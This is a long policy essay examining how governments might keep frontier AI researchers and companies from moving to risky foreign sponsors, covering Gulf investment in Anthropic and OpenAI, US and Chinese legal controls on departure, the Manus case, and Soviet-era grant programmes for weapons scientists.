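A public argument over whether AI companies should deal with such governments began in July 2025, when Wired obtained a staff message from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, and accepted that this would probably enrich "dictators". He called that "a real downside" but thought that never letting a bad person benefit was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

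His reason was financial. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and thought staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. A year earlier, the company had refused Saudi money on national security grounds. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* contrasts the memo with his earlier view that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

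Amodei distinguished between taking Gulf money and building data centres in the Gulf. Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic* that he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control of AI hardware, and blamed Washington for failing to stop a "race to the bottom" among companies. Kurko (2025) reports in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that he also foresaw a problem with his own plan, because investors who might join later rounds would have some "soft power", which could make their other requests harder to refuse.

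Anthropic went ahead. The table draws on Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), Anthropic's announcement (2026), Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*, and Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (2026). MGX is Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund.

| When | Amount raised | Gulf state investors | Company valuation |
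|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | Qatar Investment Authority | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | MGX (as a co-leader) and Qatar Investment Authority | $380 billion |
| Later in 2026 | $65 billion | MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | $965 billion |

MGX bought more shares when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November. Varghese reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake at the close on November 19. That is more than half of what Epoch AI estimates the full first gigawatt of Stargate UAE will cost, so Amodei was right about who would get richer. It is less clear that Anthropic still needed the money by November, since investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer. He may well have been right that Anthropic needed it in July 2025, when the company was much smaller.

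There is no public evidence that MGX or Qatar has asked Anthropic to change a model or a policy. MGX has also backed OpenAI and xAI, so a researcher who stays in San Francisco on principle may still be working for a company that Abu Dhabi partly owns. But unlike a sponsor, a shareholder with a small stake can't assign anyone to a project.

### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has gone much further. On November 2, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and the company signed four agreements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). OpenAI's models will help officials check permit applications against the emirate's rules, starting with food imports. Mubadala will use the models to analyse investments. Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will spend five years bringing them to government bodies, businesses and schools. Under the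 fourth agreement, the state oil company, ADNOC, will first use AI agents to plan oil and gas fields (*ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*).

Checking food imports is among the most harmless government tasks, and the Abu Dhabi government says officials will make the final decisions. But the same system could also apply rules on what people may publish, and greater efficiency helps a government enforce bad rules as well as good ones. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, is more enthusiastic and argues that advanced technology and "reliable government" can strengthen each other.

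An earlier project is more troubling. In February, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT for the Emirati government to fit local speech restrictions. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot's political line would be consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering its global version there and to tell users when local law had restricted an answer, which would at least make the censorship visible.

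Both projects coincided with fundraising. Altman was seeking $50 billion in February, and Abu Dhabi was a likely source. In November, regional funds were reportedly discussing a round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Amodei worried about this position, but the timing doesn't prove that the investors made demands, since OpenAI would have commercial reasons to adapt its products to a rich customer anyway.

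### The argument for engagement

Supporters of such partnerships say that if Americans refuse to sell AI to the UAE, it will buy from China instead. The Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates (UAE)* (2026) treats the Gulf as an arena of competition between the two powers. The UAE has joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the relationship as a "gold standard" for protecting models, chips and data.

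American influence has changed Emirati behaviour when Washington attached security conditions. G42, for example, sold its Chinese investments and removed Huawei's equipment. There is much less sign of influence on human rights, and Mansoor is still in prison despite the deals. Human Rights Watch complains that the UAE's partners put trade and strategy first, and says that a planned trade agreement between Britain and the Gulf states contains no explicit human-rights protections. Hedges's pardon suggests that friendly governments can get individuals released when they try hard enough.

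China could easily supply cameras, surveillance software and open models, but it would struggle to replace a large order of advanced American chips because its own developers are short of them.

The argument is weaker still for an individual researcher. "If I don't do it, someone else will" is reasonable for an ordinary engineer whom the sponsor could replace in a month, but weak for frontier researchers, who are offered so much money because the sponsor can't find many others. Their scarcity gives them some bargaining power, which they could use to ask for a written right to refuse military and police work. But because the employer is state-controlled, that right would protect them only as far as the courts were willing to enforce it against the ruling family.

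### Dependence and legitimacy

Critics think the sponsoring state mostly influences the researchers and companies it funds, rather than the reverse. A professor who depends on one government for salary, students and chips will find it hard to criticise that government, even if nobody threatens them. So will a company that expects to need another $20 billion from that government next year.

The other objection is that partnerships make a repressive government look respectable. Human Rights Watch describes a long-term Emirati strategy of hosting popular global events to project openness while blocking scrutiny at home. Hiring famous scientists may have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* calls the data centre the first partnership in a programme "rooted in democratic values", but that description fits poorly because the UAE is a monarchy that bans political parties. This harm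 is real but hard to measure, and one more machine-learning professor in Abu Dhabi probably adds very little to it.

### Is this a double standard?

Researchers might leave the United States because of their own government's conduct. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a researcher who admired that refusal could reasonably question American officials' standing to criticize Abu Dhabi. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, Biddle (2026) also criticizes Anthropic for publishing a policy paper in May 2026 that warned of AI in the hands of authoritarian governments, above all China's, without mentioning that Abu Dhabi owned part of the company. Biddle adds that the United States already uses AI for intelligence, war and the repression of minorities.

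Biddle is right about the omission. A company that warns about authoritarian AI should disclose its authoritarian shareholders in the same document. A researcher who objects to mass surveillance has the same reason to refuse to build it in Virginia as in Abu Dhabi.

But the two countries treat refusal very differently. A senior Pentagon official called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). Amodei kept his job and his freedom, and his company sued the government and won in one of two courts. Employees of rival companies publicly backed it. It is hard to imagine G42's staff publicly opposing the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs their company. So a researcher fleeing American demands for surveillance would do better to choose a democracy that makes no such demands than the UAE.

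The charge is fairer against the US government. In 2026 it eased its restrictions on selling advanced chips to the UAE, and it had already left some important Emirati abuses out of its human-rights report. It would have trouble telling an American engineer that going to Abu Dhabi to work with those chips was wrong.

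## Can a government stop its AI researchers from leaving?

American law generally lets AI researchers move abroad and use what they know, but several laws restrict particular kinds of knowledge, work and employers. A president could extend some of these laws without asking Congress. China already makes some of its best AI researchers get permission before they travel.

### Telling secrets to foreigners

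The Commerce Department's export regulations cover technical information as well as goods. Telling a foreigner something in conversation can count as an export, so people can break the rules just by sharing what they remember. The regulations also used to cover people who gained technical experience in the United States and used it abroad, but the department dropped that wording in 2016.

The rules cover only information the department has chosen to control, which excludes most AI research. An engineer would need a licence to tell people in many countries how to manufacture the most advanced chips, but would not need one to tell a civilian laboratory in Abu Dhabi about an unpublished way to train a model with half the chips.

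Published information is exempt, and so is fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. If the department began to control training methods, a professor could probably still discuss published ones with anyone, but an engineer from OpenAI would need a licence to describe the company's secret ones to a new foreign employer.

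The deemed-export rule applies the same limits inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. In 2008, a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, under a similar law for military technology. He was found guilty of sharing data from an Air Force drone project with two graduate students from China and Iran, and was sentenced to four years in prison. Such rules limit what foreign researchers can learn at an American laboratory but don't restrict where they can go afterwards.

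The Commerce Department relied partly on the deemed-export rule for its June 2026 order against Anthropic. Harvard Law Review doubts that the rule covers ordinary users, who see a model's answers but never its code or weights. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the legal authority plausible. Both sources treat the weights as technology, so the order had a stronger legal basis as applied to the few employees who handle them.

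The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which notifies a particular company or person that something now needs a licence. The department could try sending a similar letter about a secret training method to a laboratory or to a researcher who was about to leave. But the regulation it cited in June concerns military intelligence in listed countries, including China and Russia. The UAE isn't listed, so a researcher bound for a civilian laboratory in Abu Dhabi would have a good case in court.

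### Working for a foreign programme

Other rules restrict the work Americans may do, even if they reveal no secrets. US citizens and permanent residents need a Commerce Department licence before they knowingly help anyone build weapons of mass destruction, or help the military intelligence services of listed countries. This applies wherever they live, and taking a job can count as help.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring Americans to get a license before supporting advanced chip production in China. Within days, equipment suppliers pulled their American engineers out of Chinese chip factories. This is probably the best precedent for a rule aimed at AI researchers who move, because it applied to people who were already abroad and to skills they carried in their heads. No equivalent rule covers civilian AI research. If the department wrote one, researchers could still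 leave, but working abroad without a license would be a crime.

The State Department has a broader rule for military work. Americans generally need the department's approval to help a foreign force design or use weapons, even if they only give advice. Prosecutors used this rule against the three Project Raven members who settled in 2021. Some of the work that the Emirati general offered the Pentagon's software engineers would probably have required the same approval.

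After Project Raven, Congress restricted former intelligence staff from working for foreign governments, depending on the job they had held. It later made the ban permanent for a few governments, including those of China and Russia, but those covered must wait only 30 months before working for the UAE. Separately, anyone who has held a security clearance must keep classified information secret for life, including what they hold only in memory.

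### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president block transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Two exceptions in the law would help an emigrating researcher. The president can't use it to block ordinary travel expenses, such as a plane ticket, or to control what the law calls informational materials, such as books and scientific papers.

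A president could still use IEEPA against the new employer. If the Treasury put an Emirati laboratory on its sanctions list, an American who knowingly worked there could face up to 20 years in prison, even if the work involved no American secrets. The Treasury has no obvious reason to sanction G42, since the US government wants the company to finish OpenAI's data centre.

### Trade secrets

American courts have generally held that trade-secret law covers memorised information as well as copies, so an engineer may not give a new employer a former employer's unpublished training recipe. But general skill and experience belong to the employee, including the judgement gained from working with that recipe. Trade-secret law therefore lets researchers take much of their tacit knowledge with them when they leave.

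Federal law also says that a judge may not forbid someone to take a job because of a trade secret. The judge can restrict what the person does there, but only with evidence that they are likely to misuse secrets, beyond the fact that they know them. California goes further and voids most non-compete agreements. A judge there did temporarily bar an engineer from working on generative AI at OpenAI in 2025, after his former employer, xAI, accused him of copying files.

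Stealing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison, and the law applies to American citizens and permanent residents abroad. But prosecutors would have to prove what someone said in a meeting in Abu Dhabi, and the United States has no extradition treaty with the UAE.

### Could the US government keep a researcher in the country?

In 1958 the Supreme Court held that the freedom to travel abroad is part of the liberty the Constitution protects. The case arose after the State Department refused the painter Rockwell Kent a passport over alleged Communist ties. But in 1981 the Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. The State Department can still refuse or revoke a passport if the holder's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. It would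 have trouble showing that an ordinary research job in a partner country meets that standard.

Foreigners in the United States have less protection. A regulation from the early Cold War still lets officials stop them from leaving if an enemy or potential enemy could use their scientific training against American defences. The government held Qian Xuesen under similar rules in the 1950s. Officials now rarely use this power, and anyone they stop can ask for a hearing. It might cover a Chinese engineer going home to work on military AI, but probably not an Indian engineer moving to MBZUAI.

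A law against discussing AI research with foreigners would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects scientific speech. The Supreme Court has allowed some narrower limits, including a ban, upheld in 2010, on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful skills such as petitioning the United Nations. Congress might therefore be able to forbid Americans to teach particular skills to a particular foreign laboratory, though a court would want much stronger reasons if the laboratory belonged to a partner country.

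### Why a company would find it harder to leave

Redwood Research thinks the executive branch could easily stop a frontier company from moving abroad, and probably would. The company's chips are under export control, and shipping them out of the country is an export even if nobody sells them. A president could also use IEEPA to freeze the payments needed for the move, and neither step needs a vote in Congress.

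Moving a frontier AI company abroad in secret would be close to impossible. Hundreds or thousands of staff would have to know about it, and the company would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers usually move a few thousand at a time. The company could abandon its American chips and start again, but the government could press chip manufacturers, who depend on American equipment and software, not to supply it. The company would also lose access to American investors and to any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

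Redwood Research expects the US government to act even if the company were moving to an ally. It notes that the US has threatened allies to make them enforce chip controls against China and has used sanctions to make Europeans comply with its Iran policy.

However, it concedes that these measures "probably don't prevent individuals leaving with their private money". In the online discussion afterward, the essay's author added that the government would be more likely to act against a clear mass exodus than against the trickle of people to Mistral. That seems right, but the legal tools would still be weak. A government can block a bank transfer with one order, but to stop 50 engineers who have each accepted a job offer, it would need a new employment rule or 50 separate cases.

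In January 2025, the Biden administration created an export control on model weights, code 4E091, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* describes. One of several objections from readers was a doubt that any such control existed; without one, a company could legally take its own weights abroad. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Harvard Law Review treats the announcement as a repeal, but GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

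For much of 2026, the reader's objection was correct in practice but not in law, and now it is correct in both. Trade-secret law wouldn't help the government, because a company can't steal its own secrets. The government would need another "is informed" letter or an emergency order under IEEPA. The emergency order could fail if a court decided that model weights were informational materials, as one company has already argued about Anthropic's models in a lawsuit over the June order. This is the weakest part of Redwood Research's case, although a company that moved its weights abroad would still need chips to run them.

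Another reader asked why a government that lets Nvidia sell chips to China and the Gulf would stop a company from leaving. Redwood Research answered that Nvidia's profits and jobs stay in the United States, and that Washington can cut off future chip sales but can't easily make a company come back.

A third objection was that a company could move its headquarters to Europe and keep using American data centres. This would achieve little, because the US government could still cut off the company's computing power at any time.

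The most persuasive objection is that, over two years or more, the location of today's chips matters less than where companies install the next ones. OpenAI, Google or Meta could use its licence exemption to build up computing power in the UAE for years with Washington's approval before falling out with the government. Washington could then stop further shipments, but the chips already in Abu Dhabi would be on Emirati territory.

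### Who needs permission to leave China?

For years, Beijing has restricted foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. In 2026 it extended the restrictions to private AI companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), government agencies choose people whose work they consider strategically important, and those people then need approval to go abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies have asked some researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek.

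Since September, the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives have also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a later Bloomberg report. It is unclear whether this applies to the families of everyone on the list. Officials reportedly plan to add more people over time.

All of this reporting relies on anonymous sources, and the government has not published a list of names or the criteria for choosing them. But it has published a regulation on exit and entry, which came into force on September 15. Sinocism's translation of the first articles, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), shows that ministries can now bar Chinese citizens from leaving if they break rules on exporting technology in ways that may endanger the country's "industrial security or technological security". The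 regulation's other exit bans last from six months to three years, but this one has no set limit. The authorities must give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say that the regulation creates no general system of exit permits and that nobody can lose the right to leave solely because of their occupation or employer. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's reporting that people need permission because of their work. The permission system is therefore probably separate from the regulation and based on unpublished instructions. A law in force since 2013 already allowed exit bans on national security grounds.

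Chinese law also covers knowledge in people's heads more directly than American law does. Since 2020, China's list of restricted technologies has included some AI methods, such as the kind of recommendation algorithm TikTok uses. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad, and to take particular care when a core team relocates or an employee joins a foreign competitor.

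It is hard to predict how often the authorities will use the new power. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn what they mean only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. The start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until the summer of 2025, when it became a Singaporean company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it in December 2025 for about $2 billion.

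In March 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. In *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, links the ban to the new regulation, which it thinks gives a clear legal basis for similar bans in future. In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) reported that by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. In September Manus announced that it was independent again under its original founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

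So moving a company to Singapore didn't put it beyond Beijing's reach. Having the chief executive in China must have helped the authorities, and Meta had a reason to comply, since Chinese companies buy a lot of its advertising. Founders who had settled abroad with their families would have been harder to pressure. The affair supports Redwood Research's view that a determined government can stop a company from leaving, though an American company could fight back in court, as Anthropic did over its blacklisting.

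Beijing went to these lengths over Manus, which had never trained a frontier model and built its product largely on other companies' models. The sale may also have made officials more anxious about losing AI researchers, but 黃 notes that there is no evidence that it directly caused the travel restrictions.

### Do exit controls make people leave earlier?

Bloomberg predicted that the restrictions would make ambitious Chinese engineers decide early in their careers whether to stay or go, before they became important enough to need permission. heise's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also warns that the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect.

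There is no good evidence yet that the restrictions are leading more graduates to take their first jobs abroad. The restrictions on private companies are less than a year old, and the most recent count of where Chinese-educated researchers work, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, predates them. An increase may take a year or two to show up in such data, and even then higher pay or easier visas could be the reason.

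People have hurried to leave a country before when they expected its border to close. About 30,000 people fled East Germany in July 1961, nearly twice the monthly average for the previous year, as fears grew that the government would seal off West Berlin, which it did on August 13. But many of them were escaping a poor and repressive country, whereas a young engineer at DeepSeek has a well-paid job in a booming industry.

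Whether earlier departures would defeat the policy depends on what Beijing wants from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that exit controls stop 40 senior AI researchers a year from leaving China but persuade 50 more new graduates to go abroad immediately. China then loses ten more researchers a year than it would without the controls. But the 40 who stay know company secrets that the new graduates don't, so an official whose job is to protect secrets might still think the policy a success.

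Exit restrictions may hurt China more by discouraging Chinese researchers who are already abroad from returning. Yang Zhilin went home from Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot. Someone in his position today would have to consider that if they succeed in China, they, and perhaps their spouse and children, could lose the freedom to leave again.

American exit permits would probably also deter foreigners from moving to the United States, as the June order may have done.

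## What else can keep researchers away from dangerous sponsors?

Governments can also try to give researchers better options at home, and they have done this once on a large scale. According to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists worked in the Soviet Union's weapons institutes when it collapsed in 1991. They knew how to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the missiles to carry them. State funding for Russian science then fell by 75 per cent in three years, and Western governments feared that scientists who could no longer support their families would sell their expertise to Iran, Iraq or North Korea.

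### Paying weapons scientists to do civilian work

In November 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A long feud between President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament delayed its start until March 1994.

Teams of scientists applied for grants by proposing civilian projects, such as work on cancer drugs or reactor safety. Their own government had to approve each proposal before the donor countries reviewed it. American reviewers recommended against proposals if senior weapons scientists made up less than half of the team. They also looked for hidden military uses, and turned down a proposal for a rocket to launch several satellites at once because it could have launched several warheads.

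The ISTC paid scientists tax-free, directly into their bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists got $20 to $22 per day worked, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day. Alessi and Lehman's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998) puts the average project at about $320,000 over 30 months. The ISTC eventually spent more than $860 million on about 2,760 projects with 74,000 participants, according to the National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013).

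These grants paid for only part of a scientist's time. In 2000, three quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects spent four and a half months or less on them, and GAO found that auditors had no right to track what they did for the rest of the year. Some of the most worrying people never took part, including those at four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry, which had not submitted any proposals.

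A similar programme at the US Energy Department often paid the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists in the projects it examined claimed no weapons experience. Officials at ten institutes said the programme helped them keep younger scientists, including Russians, who might otherwise have emigrated to the West.

### Did the grants keep anyone at home?

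The best-known evidence is a survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists in the winter of 2002–03, reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 per cent among those who had received Western grants and 25 per cent among those who hadn't, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball.

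People who won Western grants may have differed from the others to begin with, so the grants themselves may not have halved the risk. Ball's partial answer was that scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those with only Russian ones, so a general talent for winning grants can't explain the whole difference. But a physicist with friends at an American laboratory was probably both more likely to get an American grant and less interested in moving to North Korea, even without the grant. The interviewers also told people that the survey was meant to evaluate Western aid, which gave grant holders a reason to offer reassuring answers.

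The survey also missed the people who mattered most. The atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (Gerber and Ball 2008) reports that 130 of the scientists first selected had to be replaced because they were working abroad or far away. Anyone who had already left for Iran could not have taken part. Tikhonov (2001) did get into five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises, and his results suggested that many experts might sell their services, but they don't show how many did.

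In *Saving Soviet Science* (2011), the economist Ina Ganguli studied what scientists did rather than what they said they might do. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave $500, about a year's salary, to each of more than 26,000 former Soviet scientists. Applicants qualified if they had published at least three articles in leading journals since 1988. Ganguli compared people who just met this condition with those who just missed it, such as someone whose third most recent article came out in 1987. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so this is much better evidence of cause and effect than the survey.

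The grants more than doubled the number of articles that scientists near the threshold later published. Their effect on emigration is much less clear, and was not statistically significant across the whole sample. In Moscow they seem to have cut emigration by 32 percentage points, but only about 10 per cent of all the scientists just below the threshold later moved abroad, so the size of that estimate is hard to believe. The foundation also gave the best scientists another $1,000 to share among their teams, which raised the team leaders' emigration by 5.7 percentage points. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive enough to get jobs abroad later.

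Ganguli counted scientists as emigrants if they published a paper with a foreign address, so a year's visit to Germany could count as emigration. She studied civilian scientists, and most of those who left the former Soviet Union in these years went to places like the United States, Israel and Western Europe. Her results are therefore little evidence of whether a grant would have stopped a bomb designer from going to Tehran.

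Neither study followed weapons scientists to their destinations, and nobody else seems to have done so. About 300 people from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that no one knew how many had gone to more dangerous countries. A former director of a Biopreparat institute wrote that he had offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992. The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011) describes Danilenko, who spent three decades at a Soviet nuclear weapons institute and was later accused of helping Iran. He denies it and says his work there had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

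The mass exodus that governments feared doesn't appear to have happened. The grants may have helped, but Russia's economy also recovered after 1999, and many scientists may never have wanted to leave. Some knowledge got out without anyone emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) report that Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in 1998 on national security grounds. An AI researcher could teach a similar course over a video call.

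### What would a frontier researcher want?

The programmes for former Soviet weapons scientists assumed that a scientist in financial trouble was a proliferation risk, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* explains. Frontier AI researchers are rarely in financial trouble. The ISTC had paid out $569 million in research grants to more than 76,000 scientists by the end of 2017, according to its *Fact Sheet*. That is about $7,500 each, which a researcher on $1 million a year earns in less than three days.

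A ban could make money matter more to researchers than it does now, because their unvested shares could lose most of their value on the day it took effect, just as foreign offers arrived. A government could hardly replace losses of several million dollars per person, and voters would not welcome an attempt.

Interesting work might be a better offer. During a pause, a government could pay for research on making AI safe and give the researchers enough compute to do it well. Giving each of 300 frontier researchers the use of 500 Nvidia H100 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, would cost about $8.8 million a year per researcher, or $2.6 billion in total. That is three times as much every year as the ISTC spent on projects in two decades. The real cost could be far lower, because a ban on frontier training would leave many chips idle in American data centres.

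The allowance would also fit within the Sanders–Casar bill. If 500 H100s ran for a year at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, below the bill's threshold of 10^25. Two researchers who pooled their chips could cross it, so somebody would have to check for this. That should be easier than it was in Russia, where the ISTC couldn't see what its scientists did for the rest of the year. A government that lends out chips in its own data centre can at least see how many of them are working on one job.

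Such a programme would mostly pay people who were never going to leave. If 30 of the 300 would have gone abroad and the grants persuaded half of them to stay, the government would spend about $175 million a year for each person it kept. That is far too much to pay for retention alone. The spending looks more reasonable if the research is worth having anyway, as safety research probably is during a pause meant to make AI safer.

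The people most likely to leave may also be the least interested in safety, as Nora Belrose predicted would happen under a pause. An engineer who thinks AI's dangers are imaginary won't stay in California to study them. A wider choice of projects might help, such as using existing models to design drugs or prove theorems. The ISTC's scientists worked on fusion and environmental clean-up, and did not have to work on disarmament.

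Reviewers would have a harder job than the people who turned down the satellite rocket, because a method for finding out why a model makes mistakes can also help build a stronger one. Rejecting every proposal of this kind would leave little interesting work, but if reviewers accepted them all, the government would be funding some of the progress it had banned.

### Easier visas

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend easier visas, which would most help foreign researchers who face a long wait for a green card. Easier visas wouldn't help an American whose work Congress had banned, and they would do little for a foreign colleague in the same position, who could stay in the country but still couldn't do the work.

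The usual objection to easier visas is that they let in more spies. Home governments could pressure some of the people admitted, and a single theft of model weights might outweigh the contributions of many researchers. But refused applicants may take their talent to the same company in Toronto, as happened when the United States cut its visa quota, or go home and work for a competitor. Restricting access to the weights would address the risk of theft without turning anyone away.

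Visas can also influence where researchers go once they have decided to leave their own country. In 1992 Congress made up to 750 green cards available to former Soviet scientists with expertise in fields such as nuclear and biological weapons, and let officials waive the usual requirement for a job offer. Britain or Canada could offer similar visas to researchers leaving the United States, which would compete with the Emirati golden visa. This would work well after a purge of foreign staff, but after a ban it would help only if the work was still legal in Britain or Canada.

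### Vetting people one at a time

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel argue in Just Security (July 2026) that American laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. Individual vetting could let a Chinese researcher in San Francisco keep a job that a ban based on nationality would take away, which would remove one of the strongest reasons to accept an offer from Beijing.

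Very few employees are spies, so even a good screening test will mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, three of whom would pass secrets to a foreign state. If its checks catch two of the three and wrongly flag 5 per cent of everyone else, the company will have a list of about 152 suspects, 150 of them innocent. Dismissing them all would leave those 150 experts resentful and out of work, which could make them more open to offers from dangerous sponsors.

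A laboratory could avoid most of this harm by using the checks only to decide who may handle model weights or test for dangerous abilities. Someone on the list would then lose access to one system but keep their job. Even so, if most of the 150 were Chinese, they would conclude that they had been singled out for being Chinese, as many scientists did after the China Initiative, even though it, like these checks, officially investigated individuals.

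Checks at hiring would also miss anyone a sponsor approached later. In the alleged bugging at OpenAI, for example, one of the Saudi royal's recruiting messages dates from ten months after the engineer joined. Laboratories could ask staff to report approaches from foreign states, as people with American security clearances already have to, and could tell them who is behind an offer. At least one of the Pentagon engineers who met the Emirati general had no such warning. A warning would cost almost nothing and might be enough to deter someone who was already hesitating.

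### Should allies adopt the same rules?

If Britain and Canada banned the same work as the United States, a researcher couldn't escape the ban by moving to London or Toronto. More researchers would probably stay at home, but those who still left would have fewer safe places to go.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American ban leads 30 researchers to leave, 24 for allied democracies and six for risky sponsors. The allies then pass the same ban. Sixteen of the 24 now stay in the United States, and the other eight go to risky sponsors.

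| | Working in allied democracies | Working for risky sponsors | Total abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the United States bans the work | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Allies ban it too | 0 | 14 | 14 |

The common ban halves the number of people who continue the work abroad but more than doubles the number who do it for risky sponsors. On these figures, it reduces the total danger only if a researcher in Abu Dhabi is less than three times as dangerous as one in London. Supporters of common rules could reply that most of the 24 would never consider the Gulf, which may well be true. If only two of them went there, the common ban would reduce the total danger unless work for risky sponsors was 12 times as dangerous.

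Leicht wants allies to do nearly the opposite and make themselves a backup home for American developers. He suggests they let the companies train models on terms at least as liberal as those in the United States, and use pension and sovereign wealth funds as anchor investors. He was responding to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, and his plan seems sensible for quarrels of that kind, since it would give unhappy researchers a much better alternative than the Gulf. But if Washington banned frontier AI as too dangerous to build, the same plan would help people keep building it. Allies can't follow both policies, so they would have to decide whether they agreed with the ban.

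### Conditions on chips

The United States could ask the countries that buy its chips for promises. For example, it could require the UAE to enforce the American limit on training runs, or forbid companies that use the chips from hiring people for work illegal in the United States. A researcher with an offer from Abu Dhabi would then have much less reason to accept it, because the job would no longer include work banned at home.

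The UAE might object to Washington deciding whom Emirati companies may hire, and threaten to buy chips from China instead. That threat is weak while Chinese developers are short of chips, but it would be stronger if China made enough good ones to export.

A bigger doubt is whether the US government would stop deliveries when a buyer broke a condition, since conditions are useful only if they are enforced. The government eased the rules for the UAE in July 2026, and American companies make a lot of money from these sales.

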